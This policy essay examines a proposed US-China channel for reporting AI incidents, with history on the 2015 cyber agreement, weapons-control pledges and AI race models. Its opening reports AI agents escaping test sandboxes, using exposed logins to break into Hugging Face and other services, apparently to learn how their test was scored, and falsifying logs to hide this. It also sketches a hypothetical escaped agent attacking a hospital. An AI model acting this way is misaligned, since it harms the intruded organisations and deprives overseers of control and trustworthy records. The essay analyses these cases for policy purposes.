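In July, OpenAI was testing its models in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with just enough internet access to download software tools. The agents got out and used exposed logins to enter at least four public services on their way into Hugging Face, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion article from the Office of Rep. Lieu. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies one of the two models involved as GPT-5.6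 Sol and says OpenAI called the other "even more capable".

Many copies of these models ran at once. METR, a research organization that investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. VOA reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done. That would matter in a dispute between governments, because a government would offer logs as evidence that an intrusion was an accident.

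OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face discovered the break-in early in the week of 13 July and disclosed it on the 16th, but did not know who was responsible, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

The victim learned of the attack roughly a week before OpenAI, the company that caused it. Almost all of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice, so a law requiring prompt reports would have saved a day at most.

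Anthropic took longer to disclose its cases. On 30 July it said that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. If the organizations learned of this only then, the first found out about three months after the break-in. Neither VOA nor The Straits Times reports when OpenAI detected the breach of the Australian health data portal or when it told the Australian government.

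Either government might have to send the warning, because Chinese models can escape too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems.

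The Hugging Face attack caused no diplomatic crisis, since both companies were American. Stella Biderman, who heads the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that if the model had been Chinese, people would have considered the attack cyberwarfare.

### Reporting at home

Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a system at home that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no US federal law specifically requires such reports. Two bills have stalled in Congress, although some states have passed reporting laws. California's 2025 law, for example, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

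The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator about them, and it sets no deadlines. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report breaches and other AI incidents, but it cannot make companies use them.

The US government would also struggle to check what a company told it. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

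The Chinese government has more power over its companies. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, The Standard reports. A mandatory national standard for agent safety is in preparation. But Lee and Hedlin note that several ministries share oversight of AI, and that some of them lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which have no authority to inspect a company's internal records.

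In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel now because mature reporting systems could take too long to develop. This seems right, since naming an office and testing a line take few resources. Until companies have to report accidents, though, each government may learn about those in its own country from the news.

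### What would count as an incident

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised, is misused or behaves unexpectedly, endangering life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. Chan told VOA he expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggested a lower threshold, under which an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country would count.

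The choice matters for a case like the Australian portal, as this reading of the proposals suggests.

| Proposed threshold | An agent shuts down a foreign hospital network | An agent enters a foreign government website and does no lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent: a possible threat to national security | Probably counts | Depends on the website |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
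| Triolo: unauthorized access | Counts | Counts |
| Elmgren and Koh: danger needing an urgent, large-scale response | Counts | Probably doesn't count |

A threshold based on harm has the same weakness as the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Officials who have stopped a runaway agent can tell themselves that the danger is over and not report it. Unauthorized access is easier to establish because it either happened or didn't, and the other government may find the traces anyway. A channel with Triolo's threshold would carry more messages, but these would keep its staff in practice, as routine notices do at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The governments could keep reports of ordinary computer crime from overwhelming the channel by applying this lower threshold only to agents that a company was testing or running itself.

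The two governments could then use an incident's severity to decide who is told and how quickly. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Elmgren and Koh would accept some deliberate acts, such as a theft of model weights by criminals, but would have hostile acts attributed to a state handled elsewhere. This would keep some of the worst disputes out of the channel. On 8 September, for example, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their answers, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. If officials argued about such cases in the incident channel, they would have less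 reason to trust it in an emergency.

### Who would send the message

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's rules;
3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

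A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, including technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. Private companies hold most of the facts, and The Straits Times reports that their absence has raised doubts about whether the alert system would work.

Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published three weeks after the Geneva meeting, gives the example of an American military drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell Chinese forces that the drone's behaviour was unintended. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News,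 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

For other incidents, Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts break down more easily when relations worsen. The Defense Telephone Link is also too slow, since a call requires 48 hours' notice.

They suggest that the State Department could run the American side of the channel, with technical support from the Commerce Department's testing centre. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, so it has experience handling notices around the clock. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Alternatively, CAC could lead, so that messages would go directly to people who understand them.

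This plan does not include Bessent's Treasury or He Lifeng's trade team, although they run the dialogue that produced the channel. Asia Society observes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or risk diplomacy with China, and that authority is also split in Beijing. Until each government names an office, the other will not know which one to call.

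The office would need to know that a message came from the other government. Agreed codes and encryption keys can confirm this, and would be safer than a voice call now that AI can imitate voices. They can't show that the message is true, so the notice should include facts that the recipient can check in its own records, such as when the agent was active, which servers and logins it used, and whether it is still running. Elmgren and Koh would base a standard form on existing systems for classifying AI incidents, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A duty officer could acknowledge the notice at once with a prepared reply.

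### A hospital network, hour by hour

A hypothetical accident shows how these steps could fit together. In this version, both governments have opened the channel, and people answer promptly.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | An agent under test at an American company leaves its sandbox and takes over a rented server in Singapore. |
| 5 | With a stolen login, it enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu and locks staff out of patient records. |
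| 7 | The hospitals divert ambulances and report the intrusion to the Chinese authorities. |
| 10 | Investigators trace it to Singapore and find signs of an American model. Beijing asks through the channel whether Washington recognizes the activity. |
| 11 | The American duty officer acknowledges the message and sends the technical details to the largest AI companies. |
| 18 | One company finds a match in its records, stops the agent and tells the government. |
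| 20 | Washington tells Beijing that the agent escaped from a private test and has stopped. It sends a list of the servers and logins the agent used. |
| 30 | Chinese engineers use the list to close the remaining ways in, and the hospitals return to normal. |
| Day 14 | Officials and engineers from both countries review the incident. |

The first message about an incident may come from the victim's side, since Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did. Most proposals concentrate on warnings from the country where an incident starts. A channel that also carried questions could help even when the company at fault had noticed nothing.

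The weakest stretch is between hours 11 and 18. The American company has no federal duty to search its records or report what it finds, and its lawyers may advise it to say little. If the company took as long as OpenAI did in July, Washington's explanation would arrive around hour 170 instead of hour 20. For a week, Chinese leaders would have to decide how to respond to damaged hospitals and signs that an American model was involved, without an explanation. If Beijing used the Defense Telephone Link instead, it couldn't even ask its question until about hour 58.

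Attribution could also go wrong. The rented server shows only where the attack passed through, and signs of an American model don't show who was running it. Nonzero describes a scenario in which somebody unconnected to any government attacks the American power grid using an American model with its safeguards disabled, and Americans hostile to China blame Beijing. A model's nationality is a poor clue to who is using it. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face start from Chinese ones, according to Trivium China. Hugging Face itself used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful.

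Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel. That makes sense for accusations, which would turn every incident into an argument. But if the rule also stopped a government from acknowledging that an agent came from its own country, Beijing could not use the channel to learn the fact it most needs in the Chengdu case. The two governments could allow acknowledgements in the channel and leave accusations to their diplomats.

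The channel would also have to protect secrets. If the company had been testing the agent's hacking skills for the US government, a full account might reveal what the model can do and which software flaws it exploits. China would have secrets too, because describing the damage would show how weak the hospital network was. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The notice at hour 20 could leave out the model's name and how it found the login, since the hospital's engineers don't need either to lock the agent out.

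Finally, Washington could know the answer and decide not to give it. In a voluntary channel, silence might mean that officials are still searching, that they have found nothing or that they are hiding something. Beijing couldn't tell which, and would probably fear the worst as the hours passed. Regular updates, even ones only confirming that the search was continuing, would reduce that fear, although a dishonest government could send them too.

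The pressure might build even faster if a Chinese AI agent disrupted an American hospital. American news outlets would report the damage within hours, and members of Congress would probably demand retaliation. Beijing would have to admit a failure by one of its companies just when it would be most inclined to hide it, on Schaefer's reading of its conduct over COVID-19.

### When an attack is reported as an accident

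A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same message at hour 20, hoping the other side would hold off retaliating while it investigated the claim. Excluding state attacks from the channel, as Elmgren and Koh suggest, does not prevent this, because an attacker would call its attack an accident.

How much a claim of accident should reassure the victim depends on how often attackers would make it. Suppose that *a* is the share of such intrusions that really are accidents, that governments always report real accidents, and that attackers falsely claim an accident in a fraction *f* of cases. The chance that a reported accident is real is then

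*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

If one intrusion in five is an accident, and every accident is reported, a message claiming an accident has a 20 percent chance of being true when every attacker also sends one. That is the same as the chance before the message arrived. If only one attacker in ten makes the false claim, the chance rises to about 71 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that how much the channel can reassure depends on giving attackers reasons not to make false claims.

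A detailed notice helps because sending one hurts an attacker more than an honest sender. An intelligence service that handed over a complete list of its servers and logins would lose its access to the network, while a company that had lost control of an agent wants to cut off the agent's access anyway. An attacker could send a partial list, but would risk exposure if the victim's engineers found a server missing from it.

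The timing of an explanation is also evidence of whether it is true. If a government reports an intrusion before the victim notices, it is probably telling the truth, since an attacker would have little reason to reveal itself. An explanation that comes only after the victim asks is more suspect, although the July attack shows that an honest company can be just as late.

The review that Godek and Elmgren propose after an incident would give the victim another chance to check the other government's account. For that, companies would have to keep records of their tests where the AI agents can't alter them. A government might refuse to show such records to a rival, but it would soon lose its credibility if it had a series of unexplained accidents, all in networks that its spies would like to enter.

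Asking about an incident is also risky because it reveals that the asker has detected it. If Beijing asks about an intrusion by American intelligence, the spies learn that they need to cover their tracks. China could reduce the risk by asking only about incidents that are already causing visible damage, as in Chengdu, and not about quiet ones that might be espionage.

If the victim's government doesn't want a confrontation, even a doubtful claim of accident gives it a public reason not to retaliate, whether or not it believes the claim. But it can't safely let its engineers relax. Elmgren and Koh's channel would impose no obligations on either side, so the engineers in Chengdu could keep blocking servers and changing passwords while the diplomats discussed whose agent it was.

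## Do promises that cannot be checked change what states do?

A government can promise to report AI accidents and then keep quiet about one, or promise to keep people in charge of its weapons and then let software control them. Neither promise gives the other side a right to inspect anything. In 2015 the United States and China made a promise about hacking with the same weakness, and security companies and intelligence agencies have since gathered much evidence on whether Beijing kept it.

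### The threat and the promise of 2015

American officials had long accused Chinese hackers of stealing trade secrets from American companies to benefit Chinese competitors. At first they complained in private and met with denials. Brookings' *Will the United States impose cyber sanctions on China?* describes how the pressure grew. In the spring of 2013, President Barack Obama's national security adviser and defence secretary named China in public. A year later the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers, and Beijing suspended the two governments' cyber talks in response.

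In April 2015, Obama gave himself the power to freeze the property of foreigners who profited from such hacking. At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's first state visit, Fortune (2015) passed on a report that officials were preparing "unprecedented economic sanctions" against Chinese companies and individuals. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for four days of talks. According to Fortune (2015), the administration set the sanctions aside after an all-night meeting to avoid spoiling the visit, but did not rule them out. In October, The Washington Post reported that Chinese police had also arrested several hackers whom American officials had identified.

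The two presidents announced their agreement on 25 September. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The two sides would also answer each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, set up a hotline for disputes over those requests, and hold ministerial talks twice a year. The agreement provided for no inspections or penalties.

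Two qualifications in the agreement's main sentence made it hard to prove a violation. The word "knowingly" let a government blame private hackers. Xi had already told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of China's 1.3 billion people. The agreement also covered only theft meant to help companies compete, so each side could still spy for military or diplomatic reasons. The United States wanted that exception because it does such spying itself. But a stolen design for navigation equipment could help both an air force and a manufacturer, and the victim can't see who receives it.

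Still, both leaders committed themselves in public. Xi said at their joint news conference that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property (Obama 2015, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*). Herb Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, points out that Xi had made a similar statement in Seattle three days earlier, also in Chinese. Obama said the question now was whether actions would follow the words, and that sanctions remained available.

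### What FireEye counted

Nine months later, the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), the first detailed study of what had happened. The company reviewed 72 hacker groups that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. It found 262 cases since early 2013 in which these groups had broken into a network. Of these, 182 were at American organizations and 80 were elsewhere.

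FireEye documented a steep fall in intrusions, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly chart shows active intrusions, so a long one can appear in several months. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw only 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, where it had tracked 60 to 70 groups in 2013.

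These figures come from FireEye's own investigations, monitoring services and products. The company had 3,100 customers in 67 countries in 2015, according to Weedon (2015), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. That is a large sample, but it would miss hackers who switched to victims that were not FireEye customers. FireEye also had to infer who was behind each intrusion from clues such as the hackers' tools, working hours and language settings, some of which hackers can fake.

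The American blog emptywheel (2016) raised another objection, that the numbers for the most recent months might rise later, when companies discovered old break-ins and called FireEye for help. In the cases that FireEye's consulting arm, Mandiant, investigated in 2015, the typical intruder had been inside for 146 days before the victim noticed. The figure for May 2016 was therefore almost certainly too low when FireEye published it in June. But late discoveries can't explain a decline that had begun two years earlier.

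The hacking also continued on a smaller scale. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor-related firms, though FireEye saw no data stolen from them. Another group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. CrowdStrike, another security company, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the agreement.

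### Why the intrusions fell

The agreement can't have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's conclusions. FireEye saw another drop shortly before Xi's visit in September 2015, but thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

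American pressure fits the timing better. The decline began within weeks of the charges against the five officers in May 2014. The officers were unlikely ever to stand trial in the United States, but the charges showed Beijing that American investigators could trace an intrusion to the individuals behind it. The United States then threatened sanctions against companies that used what the hackers stole.

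Xi's changes to the Chinese military are another plausible cause. He was bringing scattered hacking units under central control while running a campaign against corruption. FireEye expected these reforms to reduce the unauthorized use of state resources. Some of the earlier theft may have been officers using government equipment for private business, which Xi had his own reasons to stop.

Better concealment would have lowered FireEye's figures even if theft had not fallen. The Council on Foreign Relations considers the possibility that Beijing always meant to continue and only "intended to stop getting caught". Chinese intelligence work did shift from the army to the Ministry of State Security, which many analysts consider more skilful. But FireEye found no coordinated change in the groups' methods. Some groups replaced tools after a public report exposed them, while one used the same tools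 from mid-2014 to mid-2016. For concealment alone to explain the fall, most of the 72 groups would have had to become much harder to find at about the same time.

Kevin Mandia, who led FireEye, thought several of these causes had worked together, NDTV reported. A senior Obama administration official said the government was not ready to declare that China was fully complying, but security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

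The agreement probably contributed something, though we can't tell how much from the figures. It gave Beijing a way to reduce the theft without admitting to it, and gave Washington a reason to hold back the sanctions. A Chinese official who wanted to stop a hacking operation could also now quote the president in support.

### How the theft came back

In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three Chinese men from a security company in Guangzhou with stealing from Siemens, Trimble and Moody's Analytics over several years, up to May 2017. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative's office (USTR) published an investigation of Chinese trade practices, describing cyber theft as one of China's preferred ways of collecting commercial information. That November, the office reported that the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

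Three years after the agreement, USTR and the State Department still gave different answers about whether China had broken it. USTR was building a legal case for tariffs, so it had reason to emphasize violations. The State Department was more cautious. That July it noted USTR's findings but said the United States was still "closely monitoring" whether China was keeping its commitments, Inside Cybersecurity reported.

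Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, gave the most useful judgement. In November 2018 he said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year (C4ISRNET, 2018). But he also said that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 (The Himalayan Times, *US accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking agreement*, 2018). On his account, the improvement lasted about two years. Joyce could see classified intelligence that FireEye could not, and because he was accusing China at the time, he had little reason to invent a period of good behaviour.

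A simple calculation helps to explain why a promise without inspectors might hold for a while and then fail. Suppose a government would gain *g* by breaking its promise, the chance of exposure is *p*, and exposure would cost it *L*. It has reason to keep the promise as long as

*pL* > *g*.

The 2015 agreement had no inspectors, but the chance of exposure, *p*, was well above zero because victims hired companies like FireEye to find out who had stolen from them. The threat of sanctions made the loss from exposure, *L*, large. If that loss were ten times what a theft was worth to Beijing, a chance of exposure above 10 percent would be enough to deter the theft.

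By 2018 both numbers had probably changed. More skilful hackers lowered *p*. Washington imposed tariffs that summer, partly over the theft itself, so Beijing was already facing much of the penalty and had less to lose. The tariffs can't explain the whole reversal because, according to Joyce, the worsening began before they did. Officials had also stopped meeting. They held the cybercrime dialogue three times under Obama and its replacement once under Trump, in October 2017.

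### Moscow and the ransomware gangs

Washington tried to manage cyber risks with Russia mostly by exchanging information. In June 2013, Obama and Putin agreed on three measures. The two countries' computer emergency teams would share technical information about malicious software. Officials could ask about worrying cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A direct phone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official at the Russian Security Council. The two presidents also created a working group, which the Obama administration suspended in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea.

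The measures formally remained in place. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the nuclear centres to warn Moscow against interfering with the presidential election, then eight days away. Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation. The line worked, but there was no misunderstanding to clear up, because the message concerned a deliberate operation.

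The two governments tried again in 2021. That May, a criminal gang shut down a large American fuel pipeline using *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Weeks later, another gang, REvil, attacked the meat company JBS, which paid it $11 million. American officials believed that both gangs operated from Russia. At a summit in Geneva in June, President Joe Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he wanted off limits to attack, and the two agreed that their experts would meet. Putin did not publicly promise to protect anything on the list.

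In early July, REvil spread ransomware through the software company Kaseya to as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin and demanded action. In September a senior FBI official said he had seen no sign that Moscow was cracking down. The talks continued, and the Americans passed on information about particular suspects. On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had raided 25 addresses at Washington's request, detained 14 members of REvil and seized cash and 20 expensive cars. An American official said one of the detained men was responsible for the pipeline attack.

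The arrests were visible and useful, so Washington could check at least one result. But Russian troops were then massing on the Ukrainian border, and Moscow may have wanted to show Washington what it would lose in a confrontation. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April a Russian Security Council official said the Americans had closed the cyber channel. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the men, mostly of offences involving stolen payment cards, and released four of them in 2025 because they had already spent long enough in custody.

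Beijing and Moscow both acted against hackers when they wanted something from Washington, and their help lasted about as long as that interest did. Moscow had made no specific promise to Washington about ransomware gangs. In 2015 it had accepted, as part of a United Nations expert group, a voluntary rule that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber acts.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

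Breaking a promise to keep people in control of weapons creates no obvious victim who could report the violation. If a government secretly let software choose when to fire, its rival might not find out until a war.

The pledge Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control required no change in American policy. In October, Biden had forbidden the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures, and American nuclear policy had contained a similar rule since 2022. China had resisted a public declaration until Lima, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). In September, it had declined to join about 60 countries in endorsing a document on military AI that included such a rule. The Lima pledge was therefore a change in China's public position, whether or not it changed what the Chinese military did.

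The Shenzhen pledge of November 2026 would reach much further, but it appears in no written statement and rests on the word of Bessent, who has no authority over the armed forces. Global Times reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI that "always remains under human control", which could refer to weapons but could equally refer to a chatbot or a runaway agent. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows, so they are poor evidence of a new agreement on military action in November.

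In 2015, Xi stated the commitment himself beside Obama, and the White House published its exact terms. By contrast, the White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for comment on the Shenzhen agreement, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

### What "control", "involved" and "major" leave open

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information a leader bases it on. During the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was wrong. His job was to assess the alarm, not to order a launch. A government could replace every officer in Petrov's position with software and still truthfully say that its leader controlled the final decision. The leader might have only minutes to accept or reject the software's conclusion.

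American policy is stricter on this point. Since 2022 it has required human involvement in actions critical to informing the president's decision and in those that carry it out. The two governments could have adopted that wording in Lima, but they may have found the narrower version easier to agree on. The narrower version also raises fewer questions about secret warning systems.

In one interview, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three similar ways that would permit different things. He said that people should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions, and, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

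| Case | People involved in any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | No major operation launched without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile | Broken, unless switching the system on counts as involvement | Kept, if one interception is not "major" | Kept, for the same reason |
| An officer approves each target that software proposes, after a few seconds' thought | Kept | Depends on whether such quick approval counts | Kept |
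| A general orders an invasion, and drones then choose their own targets | Broken, unless the general's order covers every attack | Depends on whether the "action" is the invasion or each attack | Kept |
| Software answers an attack by shutting down the enemy's power grid before anyone has reviewed it | Broken | Broken | Broken, if a large cyberattack is an "operation" |

The first version is so strict that both militaries probably break it already, since navies have used automatic defences against missiles for decades. Almost any war would satisfy the third, because a political leader or general nearly always gives the first order. The second depends on the meaning of "major", which neither government has defined. A general may consider a single drone strike minor, but it could start a war, depending on whom it kills.

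"Involved" is weaker than "in control", because a person who just presses a button whenever a screen turns green is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. He noted that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. Faster decisions leave the officer who approves each step less time to disagree.

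The two governments' existing policies would not settle these questions. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China proposed to ban only weapons that combined five features, including that nobody could intervene at any point in the attack and that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Under that definition, a weapon with an off switch would be acceptable. Each government could therefore believe it was keeping the Shenzhen pledge while doing things the other considered violations.

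### What an outsider could see

A drone that waits for permission looks the same as one that does not. Only the software differs, and an operator can change it in minutes, so an inspector would learn little about how the drone would behave a few days later. Limits on AI training are also hard to check, but data centres are easier to detect because they fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity.

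Some evidence would still reach the other side. If a weapon keeps attacking after jamming has cut its radio link, no operator is approving its targets at that moment. Drones in Ukraine have already locked on to a target while the link worked, then finished the attack alone. A defence system that reacts within a fraction of a second can't be waiting for an officer's approval. Observers can also study training manuals, exercises and purchases. A force that practises with broken communications and thousands of drones is probably preparing to let many of them act alone.

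American plans are easier to follow than Chinese ones, so a Chinese analyst can learn much more about whether Washington means to keep the pledge than an American can learn about Beijing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026 that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress has passed neither. China has no comparable public debate.

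In the earlier calculation, *p* is therefore much lower for these pledges than for commercial hacking. *L* may be low too, since neither president has threatened a penalty for breaking them. The pledges will hold mainly where *g* is small or negative, which is where a government gains little from automation or would rather avoid it.

That is probably true of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, and few want to hand over so much power. A country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike doesn't need to respond within seconds. Speed matters much more when defending a ship or fighting with drones. This may explain why two of the three versions of Bessent's pledge cover only "major" action, where a delay of some minutes usually does less harm.

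### What an easy promise is worth

Sceptics can fairly call a pledge empty if both sides would have done the same without it. Governments give up nothing by making such a pledge, nobody can check whether they keep it, and a government under pressure in a war would probably ignore it. Some sceptics took this view of the 2015 hacking agreement, which they saw as a formality. This view seems even more persuasive for Shenzhen, since Beijing has not confirmed that it promised anything.

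But a government's plans depend partly on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose each side values the possible outcomes like this: 3 if both keep people in charge, 2 if it alone automates, 1 if both automate, and 0 if it alone keeps people in charge and reacts too slowly. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side wants to automate if it is sure that the other won't. If a government thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will keep people in charge, doing the same is worth 3*q*, and automating is worth

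2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

Keeping people in charge is the better choice for each side when *q*, its confidence that the other will do the same, is above one half. A pledge that raised that confidence from 40 to 60 percent on both sides would change what both did, even though neither could inspect the other.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a problem with this reasoning in 1990. In a game like this one, a government that had secretly decided to automate would also make the pledge, because it would get 2 instead of 1 if its rival believed the pledge. Since honest and dishonest governments would both make it, the pledge alone shouldn't make anyone more confident. But when the economist Gary Charness tested this with students, players who announced their intentions before choosing cooperated much more often. Governments are warier than students playing for a few dollars, but the result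 suggests that people give promises some weight even when a liar could have made them.

A promise is more convincing when it comes with steps that a dishonest government would find awkward. If a government publishes an order to its armed forces, for example, thousands of officers know the rule. Their commander would have to cancel it openly or ask them to break it, and some of them might object or talk. In December 2024, Congress made it American policy to require human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This gives Beijing better evidence than a sentence agreed at a summit, and China could publish its own rule without revealing how its warning systems work.

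Other countries can also use a written promise. Within two months of the 2015 agreement, Britain had obtained a similar commitment from China, and the G20 had endorsed the same rule against commercial theft. In December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers, the British government publicly accused China of breaking both commitments. Before 2015, Beijing could answer such charges by pointing out that every country spies, but now its critics could reply that China had itself accepted a distinction between commercial theft and other spying.

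The hacking did not stop when they did so, which suggests that the standard was no substitute for pressure. But it helped several governments complain together, and it would have given them a common reason to impose penalties if they had wanted to. The Lima promise can serve the same purpose because both governments published its wording. If a later Chinese or American leader proposed to automate a nuclear launch, allies and domestic opponents could quote that wording.

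Nobody can do that with the Shenzhen pledge yet. If an autonomous Chinese drone sank an American ship, Washington could cite only its own Treasury secretary, and Beijing could reply that Xi had spoken about AI in general. The two governments could fix this without solving verification. Hegseth's new command will need written rules on who may approve an attack, and a clear statement in those rules would bind American officers more than an interview on CNBC does.

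## Does telling a rival about AI risks make the race safer?

In one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, competitors who know how close they are to each other often take bigger risks than competitors who have to guess. This suggests that people who want the two governments to exchange information without bargaining could be wrong to expect each side to take more care once it knows more.

The effect depends largely on whether a government tells its rival how advanced its AI is, how dangerous AI is, or how to make AI safer. Models of races deal mostly with how advanced each side is, while advocates of the talks mostly want to share evidence of danger and ways to prevent it.

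### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

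The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, would have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

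Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses a safety of *s*, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, and the laggard's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win instead, the outcome is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard. The two choices are equally good when

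*s* = Δ/*e*,

and this is the most safety the leader can afford, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at an enmity of 1 and 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster is therefore 80 percent in the more hostile race and 60 percent in the less hostile one. If the leader in the less hostile race tried a safety of 0.6, the laggard would overtake it, because winning with a safety of 0.4 is better for the laggard than letting the leader win, which is worth 0.3.

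Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster when the teams know less. Their formulas give these figures for two teams. The higher the maximum capability, the more ability matters relative to skipping precautions.

| Race | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
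| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

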